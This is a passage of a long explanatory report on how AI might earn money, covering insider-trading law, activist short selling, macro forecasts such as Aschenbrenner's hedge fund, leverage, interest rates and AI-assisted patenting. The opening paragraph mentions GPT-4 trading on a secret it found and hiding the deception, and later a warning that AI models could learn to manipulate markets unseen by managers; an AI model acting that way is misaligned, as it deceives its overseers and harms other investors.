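An AI is not a legal person, so any case would be against the people and companies that built or used it. The difficulty is proving their state of mind, because Rule 10b-5 requires intent or, in most courts, serious recklessness. A manager who tells an AI to trade on a stolen document clearly intends to break the law. One who gives it both confidential files and a trading account, without any checks, might be reckless. If a careful owner's AI found a secret by itself and hid it, as GPT-4 did, the SEC could struggle to prove that anyone intended the deception.

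Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, made a similar distinction in a 2024 speech at Yale. He thought people should be held responsible for harm they program into an AI or could have predicted, and that courts would have to settle some of the cases nobody could predict.

The EU's test of what someone should have known makes it harder for an AI's owner to plead ignorance. EU rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that prevent their systems from breaking market-abuse law. In the United States, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, reminded firms in December 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use AI, including AI from an outside supplier. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that AI models might learn to manipulate markets without their managers intending it or knowing about it.

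American regulators' more recent warnings have mostly been about people who use secret information to bet. In March 2026, David Miller, the CFTC's head of enforcement, called it a "myth" that insider-trading law did not apply to prediction markets. The CFTC relies on Rule 180.1, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as modelled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said his agency has overlapping authority over these markets, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Getting Ahead of Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026).

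### Betting first and publishing afterwards

An AI that discovers something bad about a company could publish it rather than wait for other investors to notice. Activist short sellers investigate a company, sell its shares short, publish their findings and buy the shares back if the price falls. This is generally lawful if they believe what they publish and do not mislead readers about their own trades.

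The profit can be tiny compared with the fall in market value. In January 2023 Hindenburg Research accused the Indian conglomerate Adani Group of fraud, which the group denied. Adani's companies lost more than $100 billion in market value within weeks. Hindenburg later said that it earned about $4.1 million from an investor who bet against Adani, and about $31,000 from a bet of its own. A short seller earns money only on the shares it sells before publication, and, as with Kyle's informed trader, large orders would have revealed some of the news.

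An AI could examine the accounts of every listed company and write reports much faster than Hindenburg's staff could. But a report moves a company's share price only if investors believe it. They would probably ignore an unknown AI that accused hundreds of companies a week, at least until many of its accusations had proved correct. Companies would also sue over false accusations.

Manipulation begins when the publisher deceives people. The publisher might invent a fact, but a true report can also mislead. Suppose a short seller tells readers that a $50 share is worth $20 and that it intends to hold its bet until the price gets there, but it has already placed orders to buy the shares back at $45. American authorities have brought fraud charges over conduct like this. The EU also treats it as manipulation to comment on a share in the media and profit from the effect without disclosing one's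 position.

An AI developer could combine this method with its own announcements, for instance by short selling shares in software companies before releasing a product that threatens their business. If the product were real and the developer had broken no promises, an American court might not consider the trade deceptive. The developer could do this only a few times before investors began to treat its short sales as news.

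Faking news would be quicker and clearly illegal. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, so a trader would have had to bet before the image appeared and close the position almost immediately to profit from it.

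## Is foreseeing a large economic change enough to get rich?

An investor who correctly foresees a large economic change can still lose money. Profit also depends on when other investors agree and how much of the change prices already reflect. Betting on such a change is attractive because it requires no secret information or fast computers. An AI could read public research on a new virus or technology, conclude that most investors underestimate it, and make one very large bet.

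Suppose a maker of data-centre equipment will be worth $180 a share if AI spending booms and $20 if it does not. If investors think the two outcomes are equally likely, the share costs $100, and someone who knows the boom is coming can expect to gain 80%. If investors already put the chance of a boom at 90%, the share costs $164, and the same person can expect to gain only about 10%. If investors expect an even bigger boom and the share costs $200, that person would lose money by buying, even though the forecast was right.

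Anyone who predicted in March 2000 that the internet would transform the economy was correct, and Cisco, whose equipment carries internet traffic, has roughly tripled its yearly revenue since then. But investors who bought Cisco shares at their peak that month had to wait until December 2025 for the share price to return to that level.

Timing matters just as much. A share that doubles in one year earns 100% a year, but one that takes ten years to double earns only about 7% a year, which is no better than shares ordinarily do. Waiting is even more expensive for a short seller, who pays to borrow the shares. The AI systems that now do well in forecasting tournaments predict whether an event will happen by a certain date. To invest based on such a forecast, they would also have to work out what other investors expect.

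### The pandemic trades of early 2020

Public information about COVID-19 was enough for a few investors to avoid losses or make money when the stock market fell. The S&P 500 reached a record on February 19, 2020, and had fallen 34% by March 23. Some members of an online forum popular with people who worry about AI sold their shares before the fall. One member made a large profit from put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date, and concluded that the efficient market hypothesis was wrong.

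The profit on such an option depended heavily on its date. Suppose a trader at the February peak bought the right to sell the index at 3,000 points and kept it to the end:

| Last day of the option | Index that day | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 2,954 | 46 points |
| March 20 | 2,305 | 695 points |
| June 19 | 3,098 | Nothing |

The owner of the June option could have sold it at a large profit in March, but only by guessing that the market was about to recover while the pandemic was getting worse. April 2020 was the American market's best month in more than thirty years. By August the index had passed its February record, so an investor who sold in February and waited for a vaccine before buying back in would have done worse than one who did nothing. One forum member said that his best opportunities had felt obvious when he bought, but his decisions about when to sell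 were closer to random.

Selective memory probably makes the forum's record look better than it was. Some people later credited with foresight seem to have acted only after prices had begun to fall. Others saw the danger but did not trade, because of taxes or because they had never used options. Investors also predict many crashes that never happen. If 10,000 people read a forum and 1% of them sell their shares each month for fear of some disaster, about 100 will have sold in the month before any crash.

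A fair test would include every member's trades, even those made on false alarms, but nobody seems to have collected them. How predictable the pandemic was is also hard to know. Italy had only a handful of known cases on February 20, and health authorities had contained earlier outbreaks such as SARS. Still, the early sellers were responding to the rapid spread of the virus, and some wrote down that reason beforehand. Their success is modest evidence that careful readers occasionally beat the market, but not that they could do so every year.

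### Situational Awareness

A much larger bet on a public forecast began in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027 and that AI would hurt traditional software companies. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article that judged these predictions correct. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that bought shares in companies supplying data centres with chips, power and computing, and shorted software companies.

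Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund gained 193% after fees in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026, according to the German report *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*. Its assets peaked at $45 billion, according to Son's *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (2026). Excerpts from his November letter to investors, in Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), suggest that the fund's own capital grew almost tenfold in six months, from just over $4 billion, and that about 90% of the increase came from profits. That would be a profit of about $32 billion, roughly 14 times what XTX's British companies made in the whole of 2025.

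This is the closest any investor in this report has come to the strong form of the claim. A trader can put far more money into a bet on a whole industry than into a bet on tomorrow's price, because the trader has months to buy and many large companies to choose from.

Then AI shares fell sharply, and the fund lost 67% in July, as Sen and Saini reported for Reuters. Dina (2026), in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*, puts the loss at roughly $30 billion, nearly all of the fund's profit from the first half of the year. Yet Bloomberg reports that the fund was up 88.5% from January through September. The two percentages can both be right because $100 invested on January 1 was worth $539 at the end of June, about $178 a month later and $189 at the end of September.

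Later investors did much worse. The fund was up 270% by the end of May, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, so anyone who joined then had lost about half their money by September. Anyone who joined at the end of June had lost 65%.

### How leverage turned a fall into a forced sale

Son reported that the fund had used leverage of up to 400%, or four dollars of assets for each dollar of capital. Ignoring interest, leverage changes how far prices can fall before the owner is in trouble:

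| Assets per $1 of capital | Fall that costs two-thirds of the capital | Fall that costs all of it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 67% | 100% |
| $2 | 33% | 50% |
| $4 | 17% | 25% |

According to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*, the November letter describes the fund as entering July with $1.60 of shares and $1 of short sales for each dollar of capital. This may be compatible with the higher figure, because losses raise leverage. If the shares lost 15% and the short sales moved 7% against the fund, each $1 of capital would shrink to $0.69, which matches the 31% loss that Freedom Bunker gives for July 22. The fund would then have had about $3.50 of shares and short sales per dollar of remaining capital, without making any new trades.

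The fund's short sales gave it little protection. It had bet against Micron, whose shares fell about 30%, but its holdings in two other memory-chip makers, SK Hynix and Kioxia, fell 55–65%. Some of the software and outsourcing shares it had sold short rose as much as 50%.

The AI boom had not stopped. Duprey (2026) notes in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* that revenue at the cloud company Nebius had risen by 571% and profit at SK Hynix had risen by 632%, yet their shares fell by about 27% to 51% in a month. Aschenbrenner had been right that demand would grow, but his lenders cared about the market price, which fell anyway.

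When a borrower's losses grow, lenders make a margin call, a demand for more cash or other security. Suppose a trader has $100 of capital and $300 of loans, and holds $400 of shares. A 10% fall leaves $360 of shares and $60 of capital, so leverage, the ratio of shares to capital, rises from four to six. To get it back to four, the trader has to sell $120 of shares, a third of the total. If prices then return to their original level, the trader has about $87, instead of the $100 they would have had without the forced sale. A large trader does worse, because their selling pushes prices down and can cause another margin call.

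On July 29 the fund tried to sell some of its private Anthropic shares to raise money. Anthropic had to approve any transfer, so the fund approached firms that already held shares, offering a 20% discount and a 12-hour deadline. A trader who has to raise money this way reveals its weakness to the people best placed to profit from it. The investor David Mann, who also got a call, told the Wall Street Journal that he immediately inferred Aschenbrenner was being forced to sell.

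*Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that the investment firm Citadel bought the part of the stock portfolio that the fund had financed with loans. NDTV Profit puts the sale at about $16 billion. The shares reportedly rose by 20% or more the same day. A 20% rise on $16 billion is $3.2 billion, but the fund might not have made that much by waiting, since prices may have risen partly because its forced selling had ended.

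Leverage doesn't explain the entire loss. Aschenbrenner wrote that a better-built fund would still have lost at least half its value in July. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. By the end of September, about two-thirds of its listed American holdings were call options, which give the right to buy at a fixed price. They can't cause a margin call, but they expire, so their owner still has to get the timing right. NDTV Profit reports that every listed holding the fund disclosed for that date had fallen by mid-November, and that its largest, SharonAI, fell 58% in October.

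The stake in Anthropic did much better. The fund had invested when the company was worth about $60 billion, and the shares had risen 14.8-fold by the time Anthropic went public in November. According to *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie*, they made up about half of the roughly $10 billion the fund still managed. But Anthropic was a private company when the fund invested, so an investor needed access as well as a good forecast to buy the shares.

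### What did the fund use Claude for?

The fund's results are weak evidence about what an AI could earn, since people seem to have made its main forecast. Duprey reports that the fund was spending $18 million a year on Claude to help pick shares, down from a rate of $23 million on October 30. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* gives an annual rate of about $20 million for 28 employees, or roughly $700,000 each. The figures probably differ because each projects a full year's spending from a different moment.

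All of them come from after the July crash, so they don't show how much Claude contributed to the gains or the losses. The fund also hasn't published a list of trades that Claude proposed. Freedom Bunker says the fund admitted in its November letter that, until recently, Claude kept getting confused about why memory-chip shares, one of the fund's most profitable ideas, had risen so much. The fund's use of Claude looks more like very expensive research assistance than a test of an AI trader.

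### Limits to arbitrage

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) why investors who find a mispriced asset often can't correct its price. Most such investors manage other people's money, and clients who don't understand a trade judge the manager by recent results. If the price moves further from the true value, the trade becomes more attractive, but the clients see a loss and withdraw their money.

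In their model, the money a fund has left after its first period is:

money left = starting money − a × money invested × fractional fall in price

The number a measures how strongly clients respond to losses. When a is 1, the fund shrinks only by what its investments lose, because clients withdraw nothing, but they do withdraw money when a is higher. Suppose a fund invests $100 in shares that cost $80 each and are certain to be worth $100 each eventually, but the price first drops 25%, to $60. If a is 1, the fund has $75 left. If a is 2, clients withdraw another $25, leaving $50.

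Before the fall, the fund's expected gain is 25%. After the fall, the expected gain is 67%, but the fund has only half as much money to invest. When the price reaches $100, the $50 grows to about $83. With the $25 they withdrew, the clients end up with about $108 instead of $125. A manager who expects this may invest less at the start, which leaves more of the pricing error in place.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management became a famous example of this the year after Shleifer and Vishny's article. Two of its partners had won the Nobel prize in economics, and it borrowed more than $25 for each dollar of capital to bet that small differences between bond prices would shrink. After Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998, the differences widened and the fund lost over $4 billion. A group of banks took it over and eventually got their money back with a small profit.

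Investors can also withdraw when they have plenty of money. Jane Street had invested in Situational Awareness and lost money on it in July. Fortune (2026) reports that a Jane Street partner then told colleagues the recent losses had made the firm "more selective about risk", even though it had earned more than $40 billion from trading that year.

An investor can prepare for a long wait. Michael Burry began betting against American mortgage bonds in 2005, two years before most of them collapsed. He used contracts whose yearly cost he knew in advance, and when his clients wanted their money back, he blocked some of the withdrawals. Both decisions gave him much more time to be proved right than an ordinary margin loan would have.

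### Do interest rates reflect expectations about AI?

Aschenbrenner bet on companies, but an investor who expected AI to transform the whole economy could also bet on interest rates. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should rise if markets expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill them by then have no reason to save for a later date either. Borrowers would therefore have to offer higher rates. A standard formula combines the two effects:

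real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, γ of 1 and expected growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were below 2%, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

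They also pointed out how someone who disagreed could profit. If the real rate is 1.5%, a bond that will pay $100 after inflation in 30 years costs about $64. If the rate rises to 3%, the price falls to $41, and someone who sold the bond short makes $23. The American government has roughly $30 trillion of bonds outstanding, so even a very large fund could make this bet without running out of bonds to sell.

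However, interest rates might not rise very far even if investors think transformative AI is fairly likely. If AI has killed everyone or made them extremely rich by the time the bond pays out, the $100 will be worth almost nothing to the bond's owner. A 20% chance of this would therefore lower the bond's price by at most about 20%, which would raise the yearly rate by 0.74 percentage points. For a 50% chance, the rise would be 2.3 points. Rates also move by that much for many other reasons.

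Critics of the interest-rate argument doubted that bond traders had considered AI. One defender replied that this amounts to rejecting the efficient market hypothesis, the argument's starting premise. That is a fair reply, but it means a believer in transformative AI has to accept either that low rates are evidence that transformative AI is far off, or that bonds are mispriced and there is a profit to be made.

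Even then, an investor profits only if others change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction in 2040 gains nothing if bond prices adjust only on the last day. The argument also treats the population as a single saver. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, and so might rich people who expect to own most of the new wealth but want to keep their position. This extra saving would push interest rates down.

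Later evidence is inconclusive. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas one would expect them to rise if the releases had convinced investors that transformative AI was near. The releases might have disappointed investors who had expected more, or made extreme outcomes seem less likely.

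Over a longer period, however, the 30-year real yield on American government bonds rose, from roughly 1.5% in January 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025, so a patient bet against these bonds could have made money. If expectations of AI explained the full percentage-point rise, the formula would imply about a 26% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. But government borrowing and central bank policy could explain the rise just as well.

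The causes of high real rates were no clearer in 2026. In July, *From Energy Shock to Price Discovery* (Foehrenbach, 2026) described real rates as high and discussed an energy shock and a change of approach at the Federal Reserve. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* (2026) called the Iran conflict and its effect on energy prices the dominant influence on global markets. Because these events could also have raised rates, high rates in 2026 are very weak evidence that investors had come to expect transformative AI.

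### What could a better forecaster change?

A better forecaster could estimate more accurately how likely a change is, when it will come and how much of it prices already reflect. Those estimates would help it size its bets, as in Kelly's rule, and avoid overpaying for good companies. It might also notice when too many investors have borrowed to make the same trade. According to Freedom Bunker's article, its writers saw this happening in mid-June, when the cost of borrowing to hold AI shares was rising quickly. If they did, a careful AI could have seen it too and reduced its leverage before July.

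A temporary fall in prices can ruin an investor who has borrowed to buy shares, even one who correctly predicted where prices would end up. Suppose an AI knows that a group of shares will be worth four times as much in three years, but not that they will first fall by half. An owner who invests only their own money ends up with four times the original sum. An owner who borrows an equal amount to buy more shares loses everything when the price halves. If the AI also knew when the fall would start and end, its owner could sell beforehand, buy back at half the price and end up with eight times the original sum, twice as much as from holding the shares throughout.

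The AI would have much less influence over its lenders. A bank judges a loan backed by shares by what it could sell them for today, and it can't easily tell a forecaster who is early from one who is wrong. A long record of success might persuade the bank to wait a little, but Aschenbrenner had one of the best recent records in finance when his lenders demanded more collateral.

He may well be right again. His letter forecasts that Anthropic could have revenue at a rate of $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Analysts expect about $130 billion for that whole year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. A year-end rate is not directly comparable to a full-year total, but his forecast is clearly far more optimistic. Yet Anthropic's shares fell from a high of $115.10 on November 19, their first day of trading, to a low of $73.85 six days later. Someone who had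 bought at the high with two-thirds borrowed money would have lost everything long before anyone could check the forecasts.

An AI's owner can avoid the problem by not borrowing, but will then make money more slowly, even with excellent foresight. An owner who started with $1 million and quadrupled it every three years would need five correct forecasts in a row, and 15 years, to reach $1 billion. A company with $10 billion to spare could make $30 billion from the first forecast alone, if it could buy enough shares without pushing up their price.

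## Could an AI's owner patent inventions before everyone else, and would it pay?

An AI could propose inventions and write patent applications far faster than people can, but it would speed up the later steps much less. Someone usually has to test the invention, the patent office takes almost two years to respond, and the owner earns nothing until a customer pays. The attraction over betting on share prices is that the income doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds.

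### From filing to renewal

Suppose an AI proposes a coating that makes batteries last longer. Its owner should file for a patent quickly, because the United States has favoured the first inventor to file since 2013. For $325, the owner can file a provisional application, which examiners don't read but which secures a filing date for a year. An AI could write one in minutes, and if a rival's AI had the same idea, filing a day earlier could decide who gets the patent. But the filing date covers only what the application describes, so filing a vague idea early gains little.

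An examiner later checks whether the invention is new. A claim, which is a numbered sentence defining what the owner may stop others from doing, fails if one earlier document describes everything in it. AI is very useful here because it can search millions of documents before the owner pays any fees. Zuhn (2026) describes a pilot programme in which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) uses its own AI to search for earlier documents before examination. But outsiders can't search most applications filed in the last 18 months, because the office keeps them secret, and those applications can still defeat a later filing.

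The examiner also asks whether the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person, who may combine ideas from several documents. An AI can predict the objections and draft replies, but it can't change what was already public.

The application must also teach a skilled person how to make and use the invention, a requirement called enablement. US law doesn't require the inventor to have built it. Applicants may describe experiments that nobody has done, as long as they don't present them as real, and an AI could write thousands of these. But if the invention doesn't work, the patent is worthless.

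The USPTO normally publishes an application 18 months after the first filing. Rivals' AIs can read it that day and start looking for a coating that the claims don't cover. The owner can keep a US application secret until the patent is granted, but only by not seeking patents in most other countries.

According to Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026), an applicant waits 22 months on average for the first substantive response. The typical invention is therefore public about four months before its owner learns what the examiner thinks of it. Examiners initially reject most applications, and applicants reply by arguing or by narrowing their claims. An AI could reply the same day, but the application would then wait for the examiner again. The owner can sue competitors only after the patent is granted, and must pay renewal fees three times to keep it for the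 full term.

### The bill for 100,000 applications

USPTO's *Current fee schedule* makes it possible to work out what a very large patent programme would cost in the United States, if the office granted every application and the owner renewed every patent:

| Payment | One application | 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Filing, search and examination | $2,000 | $200 million |
| Issue of the patent | $1,290 | $129 million |
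| Renewal after 3.5 years | $2,150 | $215 million |
| Renewal after 7.5 years | $4,040 | $404 million |
| Renewal after 11.5 years | $8,280 | $828 million |
| Total | $17,760 | $1.78 billion |

A leading AI company could afford this. It could also let useless patents lapse, so it would only have to spend the $329 million needed to get them all granted. If one patent in a thousand turned out to be worth $10 million, the programme would be worth $1 billion. The best financial argument for filing in bulk is that each application costs little and might cover an invention that becomes valuable.

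Patent lawyers and laboratory tests would cost more than the official fees. At $10,000 per application, lawyers would add $1 billion, though an AI could do most of their drafting. Tests at $50,000 per invention would add $5 billion. An international application costs at least another $4,101 if the USPTO does the search, and the owner would still have to apply separately in each country where it wants a patent.

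The fees also discourage an AI from writing enormous applications. Each claim after the twentieth costs $200, so an application with 200 claims would cost an extra $36,000.

USPTO could not process so many applications quickly. It had 776,995 unexamined applications in April 2026, so 100,000 more would have increased the backlog by 13%. Between 2020 and January 2025, the backlog grew by almost 262,000 and the wait for a first response rose from 14.8 to 20.5 months, according to USPTO's annual report. At that ratio, the programme would add about two months to everyone's wait. Applicants can pay $4,515 for faster examination, but in 2025 USPTO set the limit on these requests at 20,000 a year.

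### Who is the inventor?

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether an AI could be an inventor by applying in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, with his AI system, DABUS, named as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023, and also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. South Africa had given him a patent in 2021, but its patent office did not check whether inventions qualified for one.

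These rulings don't stop people from patenting inventions they made with AI. Thaler had insisted that no human had invented anything, and the UK court remarked that the result might have been different if he had named himself as the inventor and called DABUS his tool.

USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. It applies the same test to every invention, which is whether a human conceived it. That person must have had a definite solution in mind, and knowing what they wanted to achieve or which line of research to follow is not enough. They must have known every element of the claim well enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research.

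An engineer who asks an AI for a longer-lasting battery has supplied only a goal. An engineer who uses the AI to compare compounds, then chooses one and decides how thickly to apply it, has a much better claim to be the inventor. The guidance allows inventors to use ideas from AI, but it does not clearly settle whether an engineer who reads and understands a complete recipe from the AI has conceived the invention.

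The guidance replaced a stricter version from February 2024, which asked whether the human had contributed significantly to the invention. The USPTO now uses that test only to decide which of several people are joint inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) compare the change to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where officials apply the same rules differently. Courts can apply a stricter standard than the examiners do.

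The USPTO normally presumes that an application names the true inventors, so a dispute over inventorship is most likely to arise in a lawsuit. A competitor accused of infringement could demand the AI's records and question the named inventor under oath. If the records showed that the AI had produced the entire recipe from a one-sentence request, a court might find the patent invalid.

If a person needed an hour to study each invention, 100,000 inventions would take 50 people about a year. That is a small expense for a large company. But if studying them turns out not to be enough, the company could lose the patents valuable enough for competitors to challenge.

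### How much could each patent cover?

The AI's owner would like to claim every coating that works the same way, rather than patent them one at a time. *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) makes this difficult. Amgen had described 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. It claimed all antibodies that attached to a particular part of the protein and blocked it, possibly millions of them. The US Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid because Amgen had mostly left others to find the rest by trial and error.

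An AI could list 26,000 antibodies in a patent application instead of 26. The longer list would support a wider claim only if skilled people could also learn from the application how to make the antibodies and tell which ones worked.

Better public AI might solve this problem, since a skilled person with a good enough model could find the remaining antibodies without much effort. But the same model might also have made the original 26 obvious.

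In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), the law professor Ryan Abbott argued that widespread AI would eventually make most inventions too obvious to patent. An invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious to a skilled person with the ordinary tools of the field. Abbott argued that once researchers routinely use AI that can invent, those tools should include it, which would make many more inventions obvious. As the AI improves, hardly anything may remain patentable.

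Courts have not adopted this approach, and it would be hard to apply. A judge could ask a standard AI to solve the inventor's problem, but if the model was trained after the filing date, its training data might include the patent. The same look-ahead bias makes trading backtests unreliable. It is also unclear whether an invention is obvious if the AI finds it once in a thousand attempts. Sometimes the inventive step is asking the right question, which the judge's prompt would reveal to the AI.

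Abbott's argument still gives good reason to doubt that anyone could get rich by filing patents on whatever a public model proposes. It applies less to a company with a far better private model, because ordinary researchers would not have that model on the filing date.

### Publishing instead of patenting

Competitors who can't file first could make inventions unpatentable by publishing them. The artist and engineer Alexander Reben tried an extreme version of this in 2016 with his project All Prior Art. His program recombined phrases from US patents and published the results for anyone to use. A French company, Cloem, offered a more targeted service that rewrote a client's patent claim in thousands of ways using software. The client could publish the variants to stop rivals from patenting small changes.

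A description can count as prior art even if nobody has tested the invention, and US patent law does not explicitly require a human author. But people interested in the subject must be able to find the document with reasonable effort. To show that a later invention is not new, the document must also describe that invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. US courts presume that published documents meet this test, and the patent applicant must show otherwise. A document that fails it may still help show that an invention is obvious.

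Most of Reben's random combinations would probably fail as prior art because they don't explain how to make anything. Workable instructions from a modern AI would have a much better chance. However, the USPTO asked the public in 2024 how to treat AI-generated prior art, and the question remains unsettled.

Publishing is also much cheaper than patenting. A competitor could publish improvements to 100,000 patented inventions without paying any official fees. This could stop the owner of the original patents from patenting the improvements, which are sometimes the versions customers want, but it would not cancel the original patents.

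### Predicted crystals

An early example from Google DeepMind showed that AI can propose new materials much faster than people can test them. In November 2023 the company presented GNoME, a system that had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to make. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them. Berkeley researchers reported at the same time that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 predicted materials in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 430 years to make 380,000.

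Chemists soon criticised both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many of the predicted compounds contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. Another group, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the AI had predicted.

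Later systems searched for materials with useful properties, not just stable ones. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used their system, MatterGen, to propose materials with a particular resistance to compression. Their partners made one of them and measured a value within 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that scientists had first reported essentially the same compound in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the system found a useful candidate that nobody could patent as a new compound.

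In 2025 Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's leading researchers, co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million to build laboratories where AI can run experiments, so investors evidently saw great value in physical testing. Such testing could make AI predictions more valuable, but the owner would need buildings, equipment and materials as well as a good model.

### The dispute over Claude's enzyme system

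A more recent discovery raises the question of who found it first. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found an unusual system in DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Some of its features resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The copies picked out about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20. One copy noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for one of these enzymes. Other scientists had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed to be the first to recognise that it belonged to a system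 with the repeats and a neighbouring gene.

The search took 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it would have cost about $2,100, roughly the same as the official fees for filing one US patent application. Anthropic says experienced scientists might need weeks or months for this kind of search.

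Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his own unpublished research described essentially the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He told CNN that he had put drafts of his dissertation and other unpublished material into a private Claude account. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took the work.

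He suggested that Claude might have learned about the system from his material during training, or that Anthropic's scientists might have given the search more knowledge and direction than the announcement implied. He considered the second explanation more plausible. The two groups could also have found the same thing independently, which often happens in science. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell these explanations apart without records of the training data and the instructions. The scientist Ilya Finkelstein expects many researchers to become more cautious about giving AI tools their unpublished results.

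The discovery is still far from a valuable patent. Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that cells turn the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but they don't know what the system does. US law does not allow patents on natural DNA itself, and an applicant must state a specific, practical use for an invention. Somebody would first have to learn how the system works and turn it into a tool.

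Publication may also have affected who can patent the system later. If Mestre's dissertation was not public, it would not count as prior art against Anthropic, but Anthropic's paper could count against him. In the United States, inventors can still file for a year after publishing their own work, but Europe has no general grace period. A US applicant who believes a rival took the invention from them can petition the USPTO, which charges a $452 fee. No one knows how the office would treat a claim that the information had passed through an AI model.

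### What do patents earn?

Most patents earn little, and a few earn a great deal. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues estimated the value of patents that US companies received between 1926 and 2010. They measured how each company's share price moved relative to the market in the days after the USPTO granted a patent, and estimated how much of the movement was due to the patent. The average value was about $10 million in 1982 dollars, but the median was about $3 million. Patents with higher estimated values also tended to receive more citations from later patents.

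At $3 million each, 100,000 patents would be worth $300 billion, but this is almost certainly far too high for patents filed in bulk. The study covered publicly traded companies, many of which already had factories, salespeople and products for their patents to protect. Its method also assumes that every patent has a positive value. The owners of roughly half of US patents stop paying renewal fees before the term ends, which suggests that they expect the patent to earn them less than the next fee.

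William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the benefit from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers received most of the rest through better or cheaper products. If an AI's inventions benefited the world by $1 trillion a year, its owner would receive about $22 billion a year at that rate, which is still almost ten times what XTX's British companies made in 2025.

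Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, including innovations without patents. A drug company can keep much more than 2% of the benefit from a successful medicine. The owner of a hundred thousand untested ideas would probably keep less, because other people would have to turn them into products and would want most of the profit.

US courts have also made patents less powerful for owners who don't sell anything. In March 2006, the maker of the BlackBerry paid $612.5 million to NTP, which held patents but made no products, under the threat of a court order that could have shut down most of its US service. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *eBay v. MercExchange* that a patent owner who wins a case doesn't automatically get such an order. The owner must show, among other things, that money would not adequately compensate it. Christopher Seaman found that, over the next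 seven and a half years, courts granted these orders to about 80% of winning companies that made products, but to only 16% of those whose business was asserting patents.

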